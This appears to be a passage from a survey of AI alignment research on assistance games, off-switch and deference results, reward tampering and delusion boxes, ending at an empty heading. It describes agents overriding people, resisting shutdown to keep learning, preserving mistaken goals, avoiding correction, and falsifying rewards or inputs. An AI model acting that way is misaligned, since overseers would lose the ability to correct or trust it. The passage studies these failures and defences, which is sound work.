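Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best pair of policies needs only the current state and the assistant's belief, so the assistant can forget how it arrived at that belief. This makes the game exponentially easier to solve than a general game between two cooperating players with private information, though it is still hard. The best pair of policies describes what the person and the assistant could achieve if they agreed on their policies before the person learned θ, but real people have made no such agreement with their machines.

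An example about office supplies shows why a person might act differently than she usually would. Ana makes two items while the assistant watches, and then the assistant makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples.

If Ana thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. Suppose the assistant expects this and started out considering every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. It concludes that θ is below 0.5, plans for the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If Ana makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own turn, but the assistant concludes that she likes both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total rises from 46.92 to 51.

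Ana does better to make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, but if she thought only of her own turn, she would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. The assistant's assumption that Ana would ignore it gave her a reason to take it into account. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach well, even if that means doing the task somewhat less well.

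They tested this with simulated people who steered a robot around a grid before it took over. A simulated expert went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A simulated teacher also visited the other rewarding places. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, the robot did better after the teacher's demonstrations. It did best when it expected people to be moderately reliable. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from it, and one that expects perfect behaviour can't distinguish between the many rewards that would lead to the same path.

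### The off-switch game

An assistant that doesn't know the goal also has a reason to let people stop it. Soares's operator, or Ana, might want to switch off a machine that is about to do something harmful. A machine that is certain of its objective usually has a reason to stay on, because it can't achieve anything while switched off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces this to a single decision. Suppose an assistant is considering whether to throw away a pile of old papers on Ana's desk. It thinks there is a 60% chance that she wants them gone, in which case throwing them away is worth +10 to her, and a 40% chance that she still needs them, in which case it is worth −10. The assistant can act at once, bypassing the off switch, it can switch itself off, or it can defer to Ana by telling her its plan and letting her switch it off.

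| Assistant's choice | If she wants them gone (60%) | If she needs them (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a faultless Ana | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to an Ana who errs with probability e | 10 × (1 − e) | −10 × e | 6 − 10e |

If Ana never makes mistakes, she stops the action exactly when it would harm her, so deferring to her keeps the gains and removes the losses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the assistant thinks the action could either help or harm that person. The assistant defers because it can learn about what Ana wants from her choice, not because it has a built-in instruction to obey.

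The result depends on the link between what Ana wants and whether the assistant is switched off. If lightning were equally likely to switch the assistant off whatever Ana wanted, waiting for the storm to pass would be worth only half of 2, and the assistant would do better to act at once.

Ana's mistakes weaken the link. Once e exceeds 0.4, deferring is worth less than 2 and the assistant overrides her. More generally, let p be the probability that the action is good, and suppose p is at least one half. Acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e, so the assistant defers only if

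e < 1 − p

The robot defers only if Ana is less likely to be wrong than it is. If it is 95% confident, it would override someone who errs more than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic human model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and find a similar trade-off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's rationality.

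An assistant is sometimes right to override a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has fairly good information about what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident assistant would also override a competent adult.

### Learning everything and then acting

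The assistant is meant to learn the goal as the game goes on, so its confidence should grow. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that this undermines assistance games as a way to keep an AI correctable, because an AI that has learned all it can about its objective has no further reason to defer.

The argument begins with an example that supports deference. An AI considers three possible utility functions and starts to pursue the first. Its programmers move to switch it off, so it rules out the first function and assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of the other two. Suppose that the best possible result under either function is worth 1, and that a compromise between them is worth 0.5 whichever is correct. If the AI shuts down, the programmers will pursue the correct function less skilfully and achieve a result worth 0.7. Shutting down is better than the compromise even though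 the AI is the better optimiser, because the programmers know which function is correct.

But the AI could instead avoid being shut down, study people until it is 95% sure which utility function is right, and then pursue that one, for an expected value of 0.95. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

Making the AI believe that it can never learn the correct utility function doesn't help. The AI defers only because it thinks people's behaviour depends on that function, which makes their behaviour evidence about it. If some uncertainty can't be resolved, the AI averages over the remaining possibilities and acts as though the average were a fixed goal.

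The objection applies only to an AI whose learning rule leads it to the wrong objective. If an assistant truly knows Ana better than she knows herself, it helps her by ignoring a slip of her hand. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure about the colour, so people argue that it should let them switch it off, since they know the answer. It asks them, hears "red", and no longer needs them.

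### Errors that no order can correct

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) works through an example in which the programmers can make a mistake. A robot chooses between a safe action and a risky action whose value depends on a parameter θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A person who knows θ gives the robot orders. In 10% of cases the robot's reward function contains a sign error, and the robot doesn't know that this is possible.

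| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, value with the sign error | 2 | 54 |

A faulty robot prefers the risky action under both values of θ, so learning the correct value from the person's orders doesn't change its choice. The robot does damage when θ is 1, which happens 5% of the time and produces a loss of 2.5 when averaged over all cases. The other 95% of cases add at most 1.9 to the same average, so the person would be better off without the robot.

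An off switch doesn't help if the robot can choose to ignore it, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey. If the designers hard-code obedience to the switch, the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else. She then gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if there is a route where the switch doesn't work, the faulty robot takes it and her average is negative again.

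Carey tries two repairs. If the designers give the robot a large reward for shutting down, even a working robot switches itself off without being asked and accomplishes nothing. They could instead give it the reward it would have expected from carrying on, so that it has no preference. Its behaviour then depends on small incentives. It leaves the switch alone if avoiding shutdown would reduce its reward even slightly, but avoids shutdown if, say, the switch's parts would be slightly useful elsewhere.

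The error in Carey's worked example is in the reward function, and he notes that an erroneous prior would cause the same problems. Suppose Ana needs her papers, but the office assistant initially gives this a one in a million chance and believes that she errs 1% of the time. When she reaches for the switch, the assistant's estimate rises to about one in ten thousand, so it carries on. Three independent objections would bring the odds to about even. If the prior had been exactly zero, no number of objections would raise the estimate.

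The theorems about deference assume that the assistant's beliefs are correct given what it has seen. Carey argues that people mainly need an off switch when an assumption like this has already failed. He prefers a system whose willingness to shut down depends on one small, verified module rather than on its entire prior and reward function.

### Russell's replies

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote both of the 2016 papers, answered the argument about fully updated deference in an exchange with Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten published. He said that an AI could become certain of a very bad objective only if its designers had given zero probability to every better objective, for example with a prior that only allows for people wanting paperclips in one of three colours. With a broad prior, he said, the AI would gradually learn what people want, and meanwhile it would act cautiously, ask permission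 and keep observing.

He also questioned the option of staying on to learn, since "do nothing and keep observing" is just another action in the off-switch game. If observing might do harm, for instance because the AI is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the AI has a reason to announce the plan and let people stop it. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he saw no problem. He also argued that if the prior excluded the true objective but included one that would give people 99.9% of the benefit, they would still be far better off than they would be through their own efforts.

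Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops investigating when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen well before it is certain. He expects that, with any learning rule people currently know how to write, the average of the values the AI still considered possible at that point would be far from real human values. He agreed that a rule for learning values is probably much simpler than the values themselves, so searching for one is progress. But the AI would need correcting unless the rule were perfect, and an AI with an imperfect rule wouldn't allow people to correct it.

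The two disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of people that no evidence would correct. Russell's 99.9% describes how good the outcome is, and getting 99.9% of the prior right does not guarantee that outcome. Skalse and Abate's results on discounting show how a tiny error in a human model can lead an AI to infer a very different reward. But those are worst cases for a learner that only watches people, and an assistant can also ask them questions.

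A middle option is to make assistants more obedient than their beliefs would justify. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show that when people are imperfect, a robot that infers their preferences can always do better than one that follows orders literally. They also find that the robot performs worse if its model of what people care about or how rational they are is wrong. They suggest that robots should decide when to obey but err towards obedience, and they study ways for a robot to detect that its model is wrong. In one, the robot follows orders for a fixed number of steps and then checks whether its model predicts those orders. Carey objects that a robot that can detect only some kinds of error will still resist correction of the others.

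### Building a house nobody has described

Astral Codex Ten also reported a more basic doubt, that nobody knows how to make modern AI systems play assistance games. Until recently, researchers had solved only tiny ones, typically with ten or fewer possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10^400 possible goals.

Their game takes place in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of cubes. A person sees a blueprint of a house, and an assistant tries to help build the house without seeing the blueprint. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten kinds of block, counting air. The parameter θ is the finished house. The players receive 1 point for placing or breaking a block correctly and lose 1 for doing so incorrectly. The assistant needs to know little about the goal to help dig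 a foundation, but a lot to help decorate.

The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a policy directly from rewards. The assistant learned to do almost nothing, because most blocks it placed early in training were wrong. The shared reward also rose and fell with the person's actions, which made subtler behavior hard to learn. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

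AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level, and like AlphaZero it plans by simulating many possible sequences of moves. In chess, the program knows the rules and what counts as winning. Here the assistant doesn't know which house the person wants or what she will do next, so a neural network predicts both:

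1. From everything that has happened so far, the network estimates the probability of each kind of block at each location in the finished house. It also predicts the person's next action.
2. The planner uses these predictions to simulate possible futures and estimate how much reward each of the assistant's actions would bring.
3. After each batch of games, training improves the network's predictions, using the actual house and the person's actual moves, and makes it favour the actions that the planner chose.

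AssistanceZero built 27% of the house when working with a simulated person, while the best version of PPO built 7%. The person's block actions fell from 200 to 158. The assistant did equally well when the researchers turned off planning after training, so the planning was mainly useful for training the network.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared several human models, the programs that simulate the person. They trained two with reinforcement learning to build well. They trained others to imitate recordings of five people playing 18 games, half of which included an experienced player as assistant. A third kind combined imitation with planning.

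| Human model | Error in predicting real people's actions (lower is better) | House completed in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately rational, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Approximately rational, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation and planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The approximately rational models were much too efficient, and the assistants trained with them were the least helpful. The PPO model was close to Boltzmann rationality, which much of IRL theory assumes. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the combination of imitation and planning for their main experiments.

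They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained with methods similar to those companies use for language models. One predicted what a person would do next and did it when confident, like an autocomplete tool. The other was further trained to imitate the experienced human assistant. The new simulated person needed 245 block actions to build alone. These two assistants reduced that number to 240 and 241, while AssistanceZero reduced it to 179. The researchers did not compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, partly because it is hard to judge whether a single step left or right was helpful.

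Sixteen people each built a house five times. The first time was for practice. They then built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the imitating assistant an average of 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break the other misplaced ones.

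This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a huge number of goals and with real people. It is less informative about the dispute between Russell and Yudkowsky, because every goal was an arrangement of blocks, the programmers had written down exactly how a goal determines the reward, and each participant could see the correct answer on the screen. The assistant's set of possible goals was also certain to include the right one.

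Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the method to language models by treating chat messages as actions and the user's task as the hidden goal. For a coding assistant, the goal might be to pass a set of tests that the simulated user can't fully see, so the assistant would benefit from finding bugs the user missed. Someone would still have to write tests that capture what users want.

### Learning goals without labels

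AssistanceZero learned from games in which the researchers knew the goal. In ordinary life, nobody records what a person was trying to do at each moment. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to infer goals without such records. Given someone's actions, the model lists several possible goals with probabilities. It earns a higher reward if those goals would make the actions likely and are plausible in themselves, and a bonus for spreading probability across several goals.

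Without the plausibility check, the model could explain any behaviour in a kitchen by listing every object in the room as part of the goal. To prevent this, another language model rates how much sense each goal makes, and gives a very low score to putting an apple in the dishwasher. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that observation alone can't supply such assumptions about what people are likely to want, and here they come from a language model's common sense.

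Twelve people did simulated household tasks with a helper that acted on their inferred goals. With a small language model, the helper sped them up by 2.6%. After MindZero training, the same model sped them up by 19.7%, which was not significantly different from the 23.4% with Google's much larger Gemini 3 Flash. In simulations, removing the bonus for keeping several possibilities open reduced the speedup most, from 19.1% to 5.2%, because the model committed to one possibility too early.

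MindZero treats people's actions as attempts to reach their goals. It doesn't model a person who is thinking about what the helper will conclude, so it can't recognise teaching.

### One block as a message

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, assume the opposite, that people choose their actions partly for what they communicate. A person who does this is called pedagogic, and a robot that interprets her actions accordingly is called pragmatic. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) had already brought this idea into assistance games, but finding the best policies usually takes too much computation for a robot to do while working. The 2026 paper identifies a class of games in which one round of reasoning is enough.

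In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, with the person going first. They can make a "wide" shape by adding both blocks at the side, or a "tall" shape by adding one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants the wide shape, but the robot initially gives this only a 20% chance.

She places a block at the side. An ordinary IRL robot assumes that she is acting as if alone. Someone who wanted the wide shape would certainly have done this, and someone who wanted the tall one would have done it half the time. The probability of the wide shape rises to

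0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

This is still below one half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she had placed her block on top, the robot would have put its own at the side, with the same result. She cannot get the wide shape whenever the robot's initial probability for it is below one third, however rational the robot thinks she is.

A pragmatic robot also assumes that the person chose her move with the robot in mind. If she wanted the tall shape, she would have put her block on top, because only the tall shape has a block there and the robot would understand at once. She put it at the side, so the robot concludes that she must want the wide shape and completes it by adding its own block at the side.

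Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible result if two conditions hold. Each goal must have signalling actions that no other goal shares, and sending the signal must not make the person do worse at the task. Both hold here, because someone who wants the tall shape can place her two blocks in either order. They don't hold for Ana's paperclips and staples, where she gave up 0.02 to teach and her three possible actions couldn't distinguish every value of θ. When the conditions hold, the computation takes no longer than solving the task with the goal already known.

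The proof also assumes that the person is almost perfectly rational and anticipates how the robot will interpret her. In the blocks example, suppose 20% of people want the wide shape, 80% want the tall one, and none of them think about the robot. Half of those who want the tall shape start at the side, so the pragmatic robot builds the wrong shape for 40% of all people. The ordinary robot always builds the tall shape, so it fails only the 20% who want the wide one.

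Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier researchers had doubted pragmatic robots for similar reasons, but reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control because it responds more to their actions, even when its model of them is wrong. In the example, anyone who learns how the pragmatic robot interprets the first block can get either shape from it, but even someone who knows exactly how the ordinary robot works can't get the wide shape from it. So the pragmatic robot works better for people who have had time to learn its conventions, though the ordinary one may work better for strangers. The researchers' evidence is proofs and calculations for the block example, and they have not yet tested how quickly real people would learn the robot's conventions.

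## Rocks and diamonds: agents that can tamper with their reward

The assistant in an assistance game receives no reward signal that it could alter, because the reward depends on what the person wants. Most reinforcement learning systems are more like the office robot, whose reward comes from a program and a camera that are part of its environment. An agent tampers with its reward when it changes the process that produces the reward instead of doing its task.

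In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) look for designs that would give an agent no reason to tamper with its reward, however capable it became. Their running example is a gridworld, a small board of square tiles on which the agent moves one tile at a time.

### A reward function made of floor tiles

The board contains one diamond, two rocks and a goal area. The agent pushes an object by walking into it. The user wants the diamond in the goal area and the rocks kept out. At every step, the implemented reward function pays

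observed reward = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area)

The settings d and r can each be +1 or −1, and each flips when the agent steps on its floor tile. The designers got both settings the wrong way round, so at the start each rock earns a point and each diamond loses one. Another tile represents the user, who corrects the settings to d = +1 and r = −1 when the agent crosses it. The user's tile is on the shortest route to the objects, and walking around it takes two extra steps.

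The designers hope the agent will pass the user and leave the two setting tiles alone. Everitt and colleagues define tampering with the reward function as influencing it by breaking such a condition. Pushing a rock also changes future rewards, so nothing about the board itself makes those tiles special. Somebody has to decide which part of the world counts as the reward function and which ways of changing it are legitimate.

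In the best-known real case, a 1954 experiment, rats pressed a button that stimulated the pleasure centre of their brains, and some forgot to eat. Researchers call similar behaviour in machines wireheading. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey that also describes the gridworld, uses "wireheading" for rewriting the reward function's code and "feedback tampering" for influencing the people whose feedback trains the reward function. Everitt and colleagues also mention a bug in Super Mario World that lets a player run any code by making the right sequence of moves. A capable game-playing agent could use it to set its own score.

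### Finding incentives in a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a causal model that marks which variables the agent decides and which it tries to maximise. It also shows what the agent knows at each decision. For the gridworld, it includes two routes from action to reward:

action → positions of the objects → reward

action → settings → reward

The user benefits only from the first. An instrumental goal is something an agent has reason to bring about because it raises the agent's score. Influencing a variable can be an instrumental goal only if the agent can affect the variable and the variable can affect the reward. The variable must therefore lie on a path of arrows from an action to a reward, as the settings do.

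*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) makes this test precise for a single decision. Suppose an agent follows a best policy, but one variable responds as though the agent had made a different decision, while the decision's other effects stay the same. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on that variable if, for every best policy, this could change the expected reward. The paper proves that no such incentive exists unless a causal path runs from the decision through the variable to the reward.

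A path shows only that an incentive exists in at least one world with the same arrows, which may not be the agent's own. For example, if the reward function already gave every possible state the maximum reward, the arrow from the settings to the reward would still be there, but the agent would gain nothing by flipping them. The test can therefore rule out an incentive but can't prove one. It also can't compare the strength of two incentives, and it is only as reliable as the designers' knowledge of what causes what.

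The test can still lead to a better design. Suppose a system recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. The posts influence users' opinions, which influence their clicks, so the system may have a reason to make those opinions more extreme and the clicks more predictable. *Agent Incentives* suggests instead rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of each user's original opinions. The system then can't earn more reward by changing the user's opinions. But the model must describe the original opinions accurately. If its training data includes people whose opinions the system has already changed, the problem returns.

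When every path from a variable to the reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only possible reason to influence the variable is to learn more from it. For example, a robot might wipe a dirty window to see where the diamond is, even though it gets no reward for clean glass.

### Scoring the future by today's settings

A standard reinforcement learning agent scores each future state by the settings that will apply at that time. Its best plan is to walk around the user, flip the diamond setting so that both settings are +1, and push the diamond and both rocks into the goal area. It then observes a reward of 3 per step, although the result is worth 1 − 2 = −1 by the user's standard.

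Jürgen Schmidhuber met this problem while designing agents that could rewrite any of their own code. In 2007 he proposed that an agent should score every future state by its current reward function. If k is the present step, the two objectives are

standard agent: Σ R(state at t; settings at t)

current-reward agent: Σ R(state at t; settings at k)

Both sums run over all future steps t. At the start, a current-reward agent counts a diamond in the goal area as −1 even at a future step when d will be +1, so flipping d wouldn't make the diamond more attractive to it.

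However, the agent's aim changes whenever its settings do. The agent might push a rock into the goal area, pass the user and then push the rock out again. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways of planning for these changes, which lead to opposite results.

One kind of agent takes its own later changes of aim into account. It predicts that if it crosses the user's tile, it will later fetch the diamond, which is worth −1 per step by its current settings. If it walks around her, it will keep collecting rocks and earn 2 per step. It therefore avoids the user and the setting tiles, and gathers rocks. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would try to preserve their goals, and this agent does so even though its goal is mistaken. By the user's measure it earns −2 per step, which is even worse than the standard agent.

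The other kind of agent ignores such changes and plans as though its current settings will govern everything it does later. It expects to collect both rocks whichever way it goes, so walking around the user would only waste two steps. It therefore crosses her tile, and she corrects the settings. From the next step on, its current settings favour diamonds, so it fetches the diamond. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had used the same idea in 2016 to design agents that don't resist interruption.

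This second agent lets people correct it but doesn't seek correction. If the user's tile were in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would gather rocks, so people would have to reach the agent to correct it.

One advantage of the agent that protects its settings is that it would also protect correct settings from accidents. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice depends on whether designers care more about preventing accidents or about letting the user make changes. The training algorithm may also determine which kind of agent they get. Earlier analyses suggest that Q-learning, which evaluates an action by assuming that the best available action follows, tends to produce agents that ignore changes to their aims. Some versions of a similar algorithm, SARSA, evaluate an action by what the agent actually does next, and may produce agents that take such changes into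 account when planning.

### Three assumptions

These conclusions depend on assumptions that correspond to missing arrows in the diagrams:

- The reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read it, the agent may rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- Reward depends on the state of the world and not on the settings themselves. Suppose the designers added a bonus of five points for every step on which both settings were +1. Even by its current reward function, the agent would then gain by flipping the diamond setting.
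- The settings carry no information about how the world works. If they do, an agent that plans around its changes of aim may alter a setting just to see how the user reacts, because her reaction could reveal something useful.

Under all three assumptions, the agent that plans around its changes of aim can have no instrumental goal concerning the reward function except to preserve it. The agent that ignores those changes has no such goal at all. This second result requires only the first two assumptions, because that agent also plans as though it will never look at its later settings.

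Everitt and colleagues expect that real systems will often only partly satisfy the assumptions. Privacy looks especially hard to guarantee for a system whose developers publish or discuss what they reward.

### Choosing whom to ask

Current-reward agents don't anticipate what the user will want. An alternative is to let the agent learn the right reward function without letting it steer the result. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this using the example of a child who must become either a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1.

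If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact the child can't change. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable, because the right reward function depends only on the environment. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. This process is riggable, meaning the agent's behaviour changes which reward function it should expect to learn.

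An agent can have a reason to tamper with a process even when the process is unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can press a button that makes it want the other side to win. The chance that it will want White to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still presses the button, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

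Armstrong and colleagues trained agents in a gridworld version of the career problem, where each step reduced the reward by 0.1. They counted the mother's answer as correct. An ordinary learner initially gave the careers equal weight, then adopted the answer of whichever parent it visited first. A counterfactual learner used the answer it would have received if it had gone straight to the mother.

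| What the agent knows about the answers | Ordinary learner | Its true reward | Counterfactual learner | Its true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the banker's money | 9.5 | Takes the money immediately | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | Takes the doctor's stethoscope | 0.9 |
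| Each answer is equally likely to be either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 on average | Asks the mother | 5.0 on average |

In the first row, the ordinary learner already knows what the mother will say, but its reward function doesn't change until it hears her. The trip reduces the reward by 0.4 whichever career is right. In the second row, the learner avoids asking because the answer would make the money worthless, whereas it values the money at half of 10 while it remains undecided.

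Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. To make learning uninfluenceable, designers therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as a parent and what counts as asking.

### Learning from the user, or from what she would have done

Everitt and colleagues describe two uninfluenceable designs for the rocks and diamonds. In direct learning, the agent tries to maximise the reward that the user intends, which it never observes, and treats her corrections as evidence about that reward. An assistance game is one example. If the agent knows that the user is trustworthy, it goes to her as soon as possible and then fetches the diamond.

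Such an agent would learn nothing about what the user wants by changing a setting itself. Suppose it starts out considering "she wants rocks" and "she wants diamonds" equally likely. If it steps on the diamond tile, d becomes +1 whichever she wants, so the probabilities don't change. If the user sets d to +1, the agent learns something because she wouldn't have done that if she wanted rocks.

The calculation needs a model of the human. The agent can't learn this model by checking it against the intended reward, which it never observes, so the designers have to supply it. A simple model might treat every change in the settings as the user's choice. An agent that flipped a tile by accident would then conclude that the user had changed her mind. The usual assumption that people act roughly rationally doesn't cover corrections the agent has tampered with. An agent with a wrong model of the human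 may also dismiss a correction that it should have accepted.

The other design, a counterfactual agent, avoids specifying this model by maximising the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy. Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise the reward written in an envelope in an hour, it can write in the envelope itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is instead told to maximise what would have been written if nobody had switched it on.

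In the gridworld, the harmless policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how she makes corrections can predict that, under this policy, she would have set the reward to favour diamonds, so it fetches the diamond even if it never visits her. This prediction works only if she makes corrections the same way in the real and imagined cases. The agent may also ignore a correction she makes for reasons that wouldn't have arisen under the harmless policy. For example, she might change her mind after seeing that pushing the diamond scratches it. The agent may ignore her new instruction because she wouldn't have seen the scratch if it had stayed beside her.

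The designers' choice of the harmless policy can also determine the objective. In the career experiment, the policy was to walk east to the mother, so her answer became the correct one. If the policy had been to walk west, the father's answer would have been correct.

| Design | What it does on the board | Value per step to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | Makes both settings +1 and collects everything | −1 |
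| Current-reward agent that plans around its changes of aim | Avoids the user and collects rocks | −2 |
| Current-reward agent that ignores them | Passes the user and collects the diamond | 1 |
| Direct learning | Visits the user to learn, then collects the diamond | 1 |
| Counterfactual agent | Predicts her correction and collects the diamond | 1 |

Direct and counterfactual learners can both have an incentive to get more information. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user. These agents can also plan for several possible objectives before they know which one is right, and this may make them more careful about side effects. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, so that an agent learns in one of these ways but ignores future changes to the learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could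 replace the process with a fixed reward function, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

### The delusion box

An agent can also falsify what it sees without changing the reward function. This is called input tampering, and the photograph in front of the office robot's camera is an example. In a second version of the gridworld, the agent sees only four tiles at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. One floor tile adds a fake diamond to the view, like a small picture taped to the lens. A standard agent covers all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then goes to look at the goal area.

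In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave the problem a general form. They imagined a delusion box, a device between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent can send the box a program that turns the real observation into the one the agent receives.

They first consider an agent that maximises reward. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and let m be the average reward it expects from honest work, on a scale from 0 to 1. Programming the box to show a reward of 1 is worth at least P. Honest work is worth at most P × m + (1 − P), even if it would earn the full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box by the time that

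P > 1 / (2 − m)

If m is 0.6, the threshold is about 71%. If the box exists, exploration can raise P as high as necessary, so the agent will eventually use the box.

Ring and Orseau compare this agent with three others. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations shows itself the shortest series of observations that satisfies the goal. An agent that tries to predict its observations feeds itself predictable ones. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason to avoid the box, because it can't learn much from the output of a program it wrote. Ring and Orseau give arguments for these results, not complete proofs.

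They then let the environment alter the agent's own code. Under fairly simple conditions, the best reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact. Once the box guarantees the maximum reward, the only remaining threat is that something will stop the agent from using the box. Cohen's agent guards its camera against asteroids for the same reason.

The incentive to tamper is weaker if the agent navigates using the same observations that determine its reward. An agent that has covered its lens with fake diamonds can't see where it is going. Everitt and colleagues note that giving the reward function a separate camera removes this disadvantage, so this seemingly sensible precaution can make tampering more attractive.

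It is hard to define what counts as falsifying an input. The camera shows whatever is in front of it, even when that is a photograph. Holding up a photograph changes how the camera's image relates to the features that matter for the task, such as where the diamonds are. But the robot also changes that relation when it turns its head, which is harmless. To distinguish falsification from harmless changes, the designers must already know which features matter.

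### Rewarding histories and beliefs

One solution is to make the reward depend on everything the agent has seen and done. If the agent has visited the fake-diamond tile three times, the reward function can subtract three diamonds from the count. In principle this always works, provided that some fixed policy reliably does the task, because the reward function could reward the agent only as long as it followed that policy. In the second gridworld, the policy is to go up, go right and stop. But designers who knew the right policy would program it directly. A useful reward function would have to reward success however the agent achieved it. A history-based reward function also can't penalise the agent for replacing it, so designers would still need one of the earlier designs.

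Bill Hibbard proposed another solution in *Model-based Utility Functions*, which is to compute utility from the agent's learned model of the world. He gave the example of his own dogs, which were out of sight as he wrote. Based on his mental model of the house, he believed that they were resting in the kitchen and judged that they were reasonably happy. He wanted to avoid any delusion that would make this model wrong. Watching a film also gave him false observations, but they only changed his model of a make-believe world.

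In simplified form, the agent calculates

utility = Σ P(z | what it has seen and done) × U(z)

where z is a possible history of hidden states in its model. If an agent is 95% sure that the diamond is in the goal area, and U is 1 if it is there and 0 otherwise, the utility is 0.95. Taping a fake diamond to the lens doesn't raise this number, because the agent knows where the picture came from.

Everitt and colleagues describe a version in which the reward function reads the agent's beliefs directly. Suppose the agent's model stores its confidence that the diamond is in the goal area as the first of two numbers, so that (0.9, 0.1) means 90%. After further training, the model might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still read the first number would then reward the agent for keeping the diamond out. An agent that plans around such changes may try to prevent its model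 from being updated, but one that ignores them has no reason to interfere, as long as the reward function is fixed and the model is private.

The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent may put itself in a state of mind that the reward function wrongly scores as success. Everitt and colleagues argue that an agent with no reason to tamper with its model will at least keep a stable relation between the world and its beliefs, so the beliefs should be interpretable in principle. Everitt and colleagues don't provide a method for interpreting them.

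Third, the beliefs must contain the relevant facts. Training a model only to predict future observations does not reward it for tracking a diamond that none of those observations could reveal. The gridworld meets this requirement because an attempt to add a fifth fake object clears the lens. The agent may then see the real diamond again, so remembering where it is improves the agent's predictions.

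### Letting a model grade itself

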